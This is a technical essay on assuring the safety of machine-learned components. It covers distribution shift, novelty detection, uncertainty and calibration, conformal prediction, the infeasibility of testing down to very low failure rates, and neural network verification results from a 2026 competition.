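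Statisticians have a partial answer to the National Academies committee's question about how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next object will be of a new kind. If a fleet records a million encounters with objects in the road, and 50 kinds of object appear only once, that chance is about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. A company could track this figure as its catalogue grew and set a limit for it before launch. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing objects are, and it depends on next year's streets resembling last year's. If a new type of scooter goes on sale in the spring, an estimate from the winter will be too low.

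## Whether a system can tell that it has left the conditions it was trained for

If a new scooter goes on sale in the spring, a detector trained over the winter will be slightly out of date. Researchers call this mismatch between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use distribution shift. The National Academies committee wants the system to detect that conditions have changed, so that the machine can take precautions and engineers can later extend the training data. It doesn't expect developers to prevent the shift.

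### Three causes of distribution shift

A system can face conditions that differ from its training because its operational domain includes some that the training data mostly lack, such as fog. Another cause is training in simulation, because a simulator never matches the world exactly. The last is a change in the mix of cases. Training gives little weight to rare cases, so the error rate rises when they become common. The committee's example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats veterans or people from rural areas.

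To illustrate coverage gaps, the committee shows a figure from the roboticist Ryan Julian in which a robot's grasping success drops sharply as its surroundings change. The numbers probably come from *Never Stop Learning* (2020), in which Julian, Swanson and colleagues trained a robot arm on about 600,000 attempts to pick up objects, changed one condition at a time, and then retrained the arm on up to 800 new attempts.

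| Change | Success before retraining (per cent) | Best success after retraining (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 98 |
| Gripper 1 cm longer | 75 | 93 |
| Checkerboard under the objects | 50 | 90 |
| Transparent bottles | 49 | 66 |
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 43 | 98 |
| Harsh light from one side | 32 | 63 |

Three milder changes did not affect the arm's success rate: household lamps, a plain surface in a new colour and a gripper moved by 5 cm. An engineer who had tested only those changes would have concluded that the arm was robust.

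The committee also says that medical models lose accuracy when they are used with another scanner or at another hospital, but it gives no figures. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning Architectures for Cephalometric Landmark Detection* reports figures for software that marks anatomical points on X-rays of the head. The best model placed 63.7 per cent of the points within 2 mm of the correct position, a common clinical limit, when the images came from the same source as its training data. When the images came from elsewhere, the figure was 6 to 17 per cent.

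Other models still work in new conditions. *Reproducibility and across-site transferability of an improved deep learning approach* found that an aneurysm detector trained on one manufacturer's scans at one institution also worked on scans from other places. In *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI*, researchers trained a tool on scans from six scanners, tested it on a seventh, and found no significant drop in performance whichever scanner they left out. Varied training data may explain the second result, but not the first. A hospital can't tell whether its software will fail just from knowing that a scanner is new, so it has to test the software on its own images.

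The committee describes a racing drone that won by half a second and then lost on a changed track, but these details don't match its source, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*. Song and colleagues report that their drone outraced three human champions, but their results include no race on a changed track. The half-second lead, over world champion Alex Vanover, appears in Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. That drone won 15 of its 25 races. Its makers describe a weakness to changes in appearance, such as different lighting, not to changes of track.

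Later work from the same Zurich laboratory supports the committee's general point. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that controllers trained on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks. They crashed even when an extra gate was placed along the path they already flew. One controller trained on a constantly changing set of tracks succeeded on 69.8 per cent of unseen ones, compared with 2.4 per cent for the method from *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024). This controller flew about 15 per cent slower than controllers trained for each track individually.

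That is a big improvement in two years, but a drone that fails on three in ten new tracks is still far from safe. Other researchers have made less progress. The controller in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) handles randomly placed obstacles but fails on a new layout.

The drones did better when moved from simulation to reality. Green and colleagues trained theirs entirely in a simulator, and its real laps took on average only 6.6 per cent longer than its simulated ones. A conventionally engineered controller can lose more performance in this kind of shift than a learned one. Song and colleagues tested a controller that follows a precomputed path, and it finished 44 per cent of runs in a simple simulator and none in reality. Their learned controller finished 100 per cent in the simulator and 85 per cent in reality. They credit its training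 objective, which rewarded progress towards the next gate without prescribing a path.

### Detecting shift, novelty and departure from the domain

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, distinguishes three reasons why a car approved for European roads can misread a traffic sign. The sign may be outside the car's operational domain, as a Chinese sign would be. It may be a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may have too few examples in the training data. Or the network may have failed to learn a sign that the data did cover. A system that only checks whether it is still in Europe will miss the last two problems.

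Engineers therefore need detectors for different jobs.

| Detector | What it checks | What might set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shift detector | Whether recent inputs, taken together, differ from the training data | Night journeys rise from 5 to 30 per cent of the total |
| Novelty detector | Whether a single input is of a kind the component was not trained on | A vehicle of an unknown type |
| Domain detector | Whether the system is still inside its operational domain | Fog, for a car approved only in clear weather |

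One detector can't replace another. In the night-driving example, each image may look familiar on its own, and the change is visible only across all the images together. A car can also meet a vehicle nobody has seen before while driving on a clear motorway, well inside its domain.

For a car limited to daytime motorway driving in good weather, the committee suggests a domain detector that uses GPS to find the car's position and a camera to judge light and fog. The camera software is itself a learned component, so it will sometimes miss fog. To train it, developers collect examples of all the ways the car could leave its domain, then choose a threshold that catches almost every departure without too many false alarms.

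A common type of novelty detector measures how far a new input is from the training examples, using the network's internal description of each image:

d(x) = minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network converts image x into, and the xᵢ are the training images. The detector raises an alarm if d(x) exceeds a threshold. Other detectors do so when the network's confidence in its answer is low.

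Setting a detector's threshold to miss fewer novel inputs also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 per cent of novel inputs while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar ones. In 10,000 inputs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. A car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it, but they consider missed novelties the more important measure for safety. They also object to papers that equate a detector's accuracy with the system's safety, since a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time may still let through enough errors to cause serious harm.

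An alarm doesn't always mean danger, because a system can meet something new and handle it well. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) treat whether something is new and whether the system handles it well as separate questions in monitoring chest X-ray software.

Concept shift cannot be detected from inputs alone, because the inputs stay the same while the correct answers change. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, for example, new scans look like the old ones, but some of the labels differ, and detecting the change requires new labels.

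### Novelties that a network does not represent

The committee's most important argument about novelty concerns φ. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to tell boxes from pallets. Outline and height are enough to separate them, so training gives the network no reason to represent whether a surface is wet. Then a box of chemicals starts to leak. If the network has discarded everything about wetness, it converts the leaking box and a dry one into nearly the same numbers:

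φ(leaking box) ≈ φ(dry box)

No detector that works from those numbers can tell the boxes apart. The committee calls networks "lazy" in this sense. A network trained on labelled images learns features that separate the labels, while one trained without labels learns features that describe how the training images vary. Training without labels therefore doesn't help if every box in those images was dry.

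The committee probably overstates this. Engineers often reuse a network trained for one task on another, which suggests that networks represent more than their original task needs. But engineers can't count on those extra features to include the one needed to detect that conditions have changed.

Developers can reveal blind spots by leaving some known kinds of object out of the training data and checking whether the detector flags them as unfamiliar. They can also vary how many kinds they use in training, plot a learning curve, and extrapolate the detector's error rate. Both methods assume that the omitted objects resemble the novelties the detector will encounter in use, and the committee finds that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. A detector that passes these tests may therefore still have blind spots. For example, it may flag twenty unfamiliar types of forklift but miss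 a leak.

Training on more varied data is the usual remedy, but it can also lead to false alarms. Hodge and colleagues repeat the example of a robot that learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its uncertainty may rise sharply, although ceilings have nothing to do with collisions. A network that represents more features misses fewer changes in its surroundings, but more irrelevant changes can trigger an alarm. Hodge and colleagues therefore want detectors that respond only to differences relevant to the task, and they list building them as an unsolved problem.

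Foundation models seem the most promising option here because they have learned from a much wider range of images. The York review describes an experiment with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Given only the names of the new classes, CLIP detected novel images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. But someone had to supply those names, which is impossible for objects that don't exist yet. A foundation model may also have seen the images treated as novel during its training, which would inflate its score.

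As of late 2025, the reviewers still considered the gap between detecting obvious and subtle novelties an open challenge. They found that researchers test most methods on small or medium-sized data sets, that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and that even fewer consider the worst case. They also cited a comparison of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance, in ways that were hard to predict. A good benchmark score is therefore not enough to show that a detector would work in a car that has to react in a fraction of a second.

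### Two kinds of uncertainty

The committee distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in a component's output. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, so more training examples reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation or the measurements, such as a blurred image, inconsistent labels or a pedestrian hidden behind a van. More examples of the same kind won't reduce it, although a better sensor might.

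One way to separate them is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. Suppose two networks each give a probability of 0.5 that a distant shape is a person. They agree that the image is ambiguous. Now suppose one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is again 0.5, but each network is nearly certain and they contradict each other, which suggests that the training data didn't settle the question. Researchers measure this with entropy H, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty:

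H(average of the probabilities) = average of H(each probability) + disagreement

In the ambiguous case this gives 1 = 1 + 0, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the contradictory case it gives 1 ≈ 0.08 + 0.92, and nearly all of it is epistemic.

The method fails when the networks are all wrongly confident about the same input, as may happen with a leaking box if they were all trained only on dry ones.

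A further problem is how to express the uncertainty in complex predictions. A car needs to predict the paths of everyone nearby. Engineers often describe such predictions with a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. But a pedestrian at a kerb might turn left or right, and a single bell curve puts its peak in the middle, where she is unlikely to go. A list of possible destinations would describe this uncertainty better, but it wouldn't work for predicting the surface of a tumour. Gap 6 concerns the lack of a general method for expressing uncertainty.

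### Calibration and temperature scaling

A component is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images a detector labels "pedestrian, 0.9", 90 per cent should show pedestrians. Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 5 per cent of images show a pedestrian, a detector that reports 0.05 for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which images show one.

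Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and temperature scaling is a simple correction. A classifier first gives each label k a raw score zₖ, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T before the conversion:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the scores are 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "bin", the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.95 at the ordinary setting, T = 1, and 0.82 at T = 2. Developers choose the T that best fits labelled examples kept out of training. They need few examples because they are choosing only one number.

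Temperature scaling never changes which label ranks first, so a wrong answer stays wrong but with less confidence. A single temperature also can't correct a detector that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day.

The examples also have to resemble the conditions of use. Sometimes developers can keep adjusting T while the system runs. For example, the National Academies committee points out that a car can detect within seconds where a pedestrian went. There is no such standard correction for more complicated uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the joint paths of several road users, and this lack is the problem behind gap 7.

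### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a stronger result than temperature scaling, with a mathematical guarantee. The component outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. Developers carry out the most common version, split conformal prediction, as follows:

1. They train the network and set aside, say, 1,000 labelled images that it has never seen.
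2. For each of these calibration images, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of images, α is the error allowance and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, that is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so they take the 991st smallest score.
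4. For a new image, they include every label whose score would not exceed this cutoff.

If the 991st score is 0.93, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.07. Suppose the network gives 0.60 to "pedestrian", 0.30 to "bin", 0.08 to "cyclist" and 0.02 to "dog". The set contains the first three, and a car designed to be cautious would behave as if any of them could be correct.

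If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,001 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls within the lowest 991 is 991/1,001, or just over 99 per cent. This proof works for any network, but a bad one will produce large and unhelpful sets.

But the 99 per cent is an average over all cases. If people in wheelchairs make up 1 per cent of cases, the set could leave out the right answer for all of them, include it for everyone else, and still meet the guarantee. If the car then moved to a district where wheelchair users made up 10 per cent of cases, its error rate would rise to 10 per cent. This kind of change is the committee's third cause of shift, and the guarantee does not cover it.

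Developers can calibrate each scenario separately, which removes the problem for the scenarios they have listed, but this requires more data. An allowance of 1 per cent requires at least 99 labelled examples in each scenario, and an allowance of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. The method can't work for a new kind of object, because the right label isn't on the list of labels.

Statisticians have adapted the method for changing conditions. If they know how the mix has changed, they can weight the calibration images to match the new mix. When night driving rises from 5 to 30 per cent of cases, each night image counts 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as much as before, and each day image counts 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 times as much. This assumes that night scenes look the same as they did before.

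If nobody knows what has changed, the system can adjust its allowance after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.01 − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the right answer was outside the set and 0 if it was inside, and γ sets the step size. With γ = 0.005, one miss lowers the allowance by 0.00495, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.00005, so 99 successes cancel one miss. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 1 per cent, however the data change.

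This guarantee is remarkable, but it suits forecasting better than collision avoidance. The system corrects itself only after a prediction set has left out the correct label, so the first people the car encounters in new conditions have no protection. The sets may also grow until they include every label, which would make them useless to the car.

### Training for the worst mix

Another approach is to prepare for the shift during training. In distributionally robust learning, developers look for the parameters θ that give the lowest risk under the worst mix of scenarios in some range:

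minimise over θ: max over mixes p of Σ pₛ × eₛ(θ) × hₛ

As in the committee's proposed benchmark, pₛ is the share of cases in scenario s, eₛ is the error rate in that scenario, and hₛ is the harm. The result can be very conservative, as two hypothetical detectors show.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by day (per cent) | 1 | 4 |
| Errors at night (per cent) | 10 | 5 |
| Average with 5 per cent night driving | 1.45 | 4.05 |
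| Average with 50 per cent night driving | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If night driving could make up anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of journeys, and all errors are equally harmful, the method selects detector B because its worst-case average error rate is lower than A's. But in the usual mix of journeys, B makes almost three times as many errors as A.

Switching between models, as the committee suggests under gap 3, can avoid this trade-off. A car that used A by day and B at night would have an average error of 1.2 per cent in the usual mix and 3 per cent in the dark one, which is better than either detector alone. A light sensor could trigger that switch. For a change that no sensor measures directly, the car would still need a reliable shift detector.

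The drone-racing results suggest that how much performance a model loses by handling a wider range of conditions depends partly on the training method. On the three tracks that both controllers could finish, the 2026 one was about 38 per cent faster than the 2024 one, and it also succeeded on far more new tracks. Better training improved both speed and robustness, so a cautious model may not be the best that developers can build.

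### The outer loop

The committee describes a continuous cycle of detection, data collection and retraining, which it calls the outer loop. Engineers have to validate the retrained system before each release. Hodge and colleagues add that engineers also have to return to the specification, because a real shift may invalidate the operational domain and the safety case as well as the network.

Retraining can require surprisingly little new data. The robot arm's 800 new grasps were less than 0.2 per cent of the data it would have needed to learn from scratch. In the study of X-ray landmarks, adding balanced data from the new sources brought the average error back to about 2.1 to 3.5 mm on both old and new images.

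Retraining can also make performance worse. In harsh light, retraining on 50 new grasps cut the arm's success rate from 32 to 16 per cent. The figures in the table are the best of six attempts with different amounts of data. Some of the variation is chance, because measurements used as few as 50 test grasps. Networks can also lose old skills as they learn new ones, which is why Julian and colleagues drew half of each retraining sample from the original data. Revalidation therefore has to include the old tests as well as new ones.

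Monitoring is hard in hospitals because doctors may not confirm a diagnosis until long after the software has made its prediction. *TRIAGE*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends tracking indirect measures in the meantime, such as the software's confidence and the spread of its risk scores, and revalidating the software regularly on new patients. It also warns that performance can decline for one group of patients while the average stays steady.

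*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several research projects that use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart to catch slow changes:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is today's measurement, μ its normal value and k a small tolerance. Suppose the software normally flags 5 per cent of scans, k is 1 point, and the alarm sounds when S passes 5 points. If the software starts flagging 8 per cent, S grows by 2 points a day and the alarm sounds on the third day, although no single day's increase would have set it off. But FAMOS found few recent reports of such monitoring in use.

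The loop also misses whatever its detectors miss. If the network doesn't represent wetness, the leaking box never raises an alarm, and nobody collects pictures of it. Engineers then have to learn about the leak some other way, from a worker's complaint, a near miss or an accident report.

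## Whether very low failure rates can be shown by testing or proof

According to the summary of the National Academies report, the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, while a safety-critical system that contains an algorithm commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The opening chapter instead gives 95 per cent for ImageNet and a target of 99.99999999 per cent, which is an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰. The 97.0 per cent figure is for EfficientNet, a network from 2019, under ImageNet's lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right. EfficientNet's first guess was right about 84 per cent of the time.

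The two numbers also have different units, photographs and hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how to convert between them. If a system handles K inputs an hour for t hours, and each input independently causes a failure with a small probability p, then:

P(failure) ≈ p × K × t

At ten inputs a second, p can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ if the limit for a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. By this measure, the gap is about 13 orders of magnitude rather than the seven the committee suggests.

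But the calculation treats every wrong output as a failure and every frame as independent. Neither is true of a car's camera, so nobody can work out a car's crash rate from the 97 per cent figure.

The committee's contrast shows how little a benchmark can prove. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs, so a network with an error rate of 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the target, would still have about a 60 per cent chance of classifying them all correctly.

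### Three billion hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no failures in N hours is e^(−λN). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

λ = 3.0 / N

To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 3 billion hours of testing (342,000 years) without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

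Testing many copies at once shortens the expected time to the first failure. For a system that just meets the ten-hour limit, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated that time as 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

A carmaker with a million cars on the road, each driven for an hour a day, would log 3 billion hours in about eight years. But the public would be riding in the cars during the test, and the company would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

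A less demanding target requires less testing. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to road deaths, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Showing that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover that distance in about 12 and a half years. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

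At that speed, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 270 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹. Driving data from a large fleet can therefore provide evidence that the fleet matches human drivers, though only after it is on the road. Such data are unlikely to show that any fleet meets the aviation limit.

### Why finding bugs doesn't help enough

Developers repair what goes wrong as they test a system, so they might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on data from six programs. One of them failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour limit after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The quickest of the six would need 45,000 years.

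Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing bugs improves a program's reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In their example, a command-and-control system needed almost 12 times as much testing to increase its average time between failures by a factor of 3.6. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

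A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that to rule this out, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without failures. This is a serious problem for the committee's outer loop, in which engineers keep retraining components on new data. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, whereas a bug fix may change only three lines of code, so hours of testing on the old version are much weaker evidence about the retrained one.

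A target of 10⁻⁹ is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They conclude that the requirement makes sense but that engineers cannot show that complex software meets it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at SIL 4, its strictest level, but elsewhere recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

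Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic about quantifying software reliability in general. He argues that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and warns that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is compatible with the calculations above, which rule out only the most extreme targets.

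### Ways to need fewer hours

Some systems make decisions so rarely that a computer can test them much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives one input an hour and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. One computer would need about 32 years to check it against the ten-hour limit, so a thousand would need about 12 days.

For a network that forecasts electricity demand every hour, the test needs 10 billion realistic inputs with known answers, but a year of real demand supplies only 8,766. Computing power has become much cheaper since Butler and Finelli wrote, but that doesn't supply the missing data.

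A simulator can generate the test inputs. A thousand simulated cars running at 100 times normal speed would cover 3 billion hours in under three and a half years. The result holds for the real car only if the simulator reproduces everything that could make the car fail, about as often as it happens on the road. Engineers would have to show, without using the simulator, that all the hazards missing from it together cause less than one failure in a billion hours. For example, Song and colleagues' path-following drone controller finished many runs in simulation but never finished a real one.

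**Importance sampling.** Most simulated hours are uneventful, so testers can make dangerous situations more common and correct for this afterwards. They draw each situation x from an artificial mix q instead of the real mix p, and weight every failure by the ratio of the two:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ failure(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose one encounter in a million involves a child running out from behind a van at dusk, and the car fails in one in a hundred of these encounters but never otherwise. The overall failure rate is 10⁻⁸, so testers would need about 100 million encounters in ordinary driving to see one failure. If half of the test encounters are of this kind, 10,000 tests will produce about 50 failures. Weighting each failure by 10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ to correct for the oversampling gives an estimate of 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁸, which matches the true rate.

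This saves a lot of testing, but the testers have to know how often children run out from behind vans. If the true figure is one in 100,000, their estimate is ten times too low. They also have to know which situations are dangerous. If the car also fails when it meets a horse, and the artificial mix contains almost no horses, the estimate will probably miss those failures.

The committee's own method is to check performance separately in each scenario. If a scenario arises once in 10,000 hours, the car can fail in one of every 100,000 occurrences and still meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Testers can show this with 300,000 failure-free trials, whereas testing the hourly rate directly would take 3 billion hours. If a hundred such scenarios shared the limit equally, each would need 30 million trials, which is feasible in simulation but not on a test track. The method also requires a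 complete list of scenarios and knowledge of how often each arises, and both are difficult to obtain for city streets.

Engineers usually have some prior evidence about a system's reliability, such as a simple design, the good record of a similar system or a review that found few mistakes. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to keep a role in such cases because people can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true.

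That remaining doubt matters a great deal when the target is very low. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails:

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

A short test would rule out a system that always fails, so experts can combine their judgement with testing to get a much better failure-rate figure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining evidence helps, but conclude that it doesn't solve the problem of showing ultra-high reliability. Experts also have less evidence for judging learned components, because they can't review a network's parameters the way they review code.

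### Proof on a network with two neurons

In formal verification, engineers try to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a set, which may be infinite. They state the desired behaviour as a property and give it to a program called a verifier.

Take a toy network that judges whether a photograph shows a pedestrian or a bin. A positive score means "pedestrian". Its only input, x, is the change in lighting from the original photograph, from −1 for darker to 1 for brighter. It has two neurons:

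h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

score = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The property is that the score stays above zero for every x from −1 to 1. An engineer could test a hundred values of x and still miss a failure between two of them.

In bound propagation, the verifier calculates the range of each neuron from the range of the input, then passes these ranges to the next layer. Here both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the score can't be lower than 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is below zero, so it doesn't prove the property. But it is too low, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x = 1 and h₂ only when x = −1.

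Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, h₁ is 0 and the score is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every x, so the property is proved.

The best verifiers often need fewer splits because they use sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Over this range, h₁ is never above (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out and leaves 1, so it can prove that the score is at least 0.5 without splitting.

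Verifiers also look for counterexamples. If the network's constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the single input x = 1 would disprove the property by giving a score of −0.2.

Verification is hard to scale because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so 50 such neurons could require 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Tighter bounds avoid most of these cases in practice, but the National Academies committee found that splitting still took so much computation that even medium-sized networks were hard to verify. It also reported that researchers mostly compared verifiers on small images, and it concluded that the methods were "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. This shortfall is the reason for gap 8.

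### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how entrants finalise their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools from 11 teams.

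The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track, so AI may soon speed up work on gap 8.

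The winner's results varied greatly from one kind of network to another.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
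| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The committee had named VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, as an example of a network that was hard to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. But the open driving model Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGG-16, so "orders of magnitude behind" is still a fair description.

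Many current foundation models are transformers, whose operations are more complicated than those of VGG-16, so size isn't the only obstacle. The transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet the winner left 77 of 200 questions unsettled. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the organisers of that test had removed the easy questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers had also removed most questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof had little chance of being caught. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

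The traffic-sign results are a good reason not to rely on accuracy. The best of these networks read 96 per cent of German signs correctly. Yet the winning tool found small changes that broke the required behaviour in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved that the behaviour held in any of the other nine.

Proof has made the most progress on controllers and other networks with few inputs. The drone controller's properties cover whole regions of its possible states, which is close to what safety engineers want. An image classifier's properties usually cover only small changes to chosen photographs. An engineer who proves that a network handles such changes to 10,000 photographs still has to rely on sampling statistics to draw conclusions about all the others.

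The verifiers themselves are software and can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even the winner gave one such answer, in a test where the designers had hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

A subtler problem is that proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In a test with 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs, while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one property was reported as both proved and disproved. The organisers penalised nobody, because their rules allow a counterexample to miss by up to 0.0001. A carmaker would have to leave a margin larger than such errors.

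### Why small pixel changes miss fog

Most image properties in the competition allow each pixel to change by a small amount, with a typical limit between 1 and 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. These limits are appropriate for modeling an attacker who makes changes too small for people to notice. The committee points out that weather changes are more relevant to most safety applications and often don't stay within these limits.

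A simple model of fog mixes every pixel with light grey:

new brightness = 0.7 × old brightness + 0.3 × 200

If fog raises the brightness of a pedestrian's dark coat from 50 to 95, the change is 45, so a proof that covers changes of up to 8 doesn't cover it.

Raising the limit to 45 doesn't work either. If the road behind her has a brightness of 90, the new limit lets the coat rise to 70 and the road fall to 70, so she disappears from the picture. No network or person could be right about every image the limit allows. Real fog would leave the coat at 95 and the road at 123, and she would still be visible at that contrast.

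Engineers need a property that includes fog and leaves out the impossible images. In the simple model, they can replace the fixed 0.3 with a density t between 0 and 0.3 and have the verifier check every value of t. The verifier then has one input to vary instead of thousands. But nobody has an exact formula for how real fog thickens with distance and scatters headlights, or for how snow covers lane markings and changes the shape of parked cars.

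The committee suggests learning the changes from data. Researchers train a generative network that produces an altered image from an ordinary image and a few numbers. They connect it to the classifier and verify the two as one network for all values of those numbers within a range. The committee calls this approach promising, and the 2026 competition included several versions of it.

In one test, the generator slanted handwritten digits sideways. Six tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. A second test used generated images of a taxiway, and nine tools settled all 60 questions about a controller that steers an aircraft along it. A harder test used generated images of a vehicle ahead to check whether a network judged the vehicle's distance correctly. The two best tools proved 8 of 21 properties and disproved 12.

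These results on small, simple images are encouraging, but the proofs cover only images the generator can produce. A generator that learned fog from daytime photographs may never produce headlights shining into fog, in which case the proof won't cover them. Engineers would have to check the generator against real images, and that check would again cover only the conditions they had sampled.

The range that a proof covers for each change can also be tiny. In a test based on indoor robots, the task was to determine whether a classifier gave the right answer when its camera moved. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but they covered movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

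### Attacks and robust accuracy

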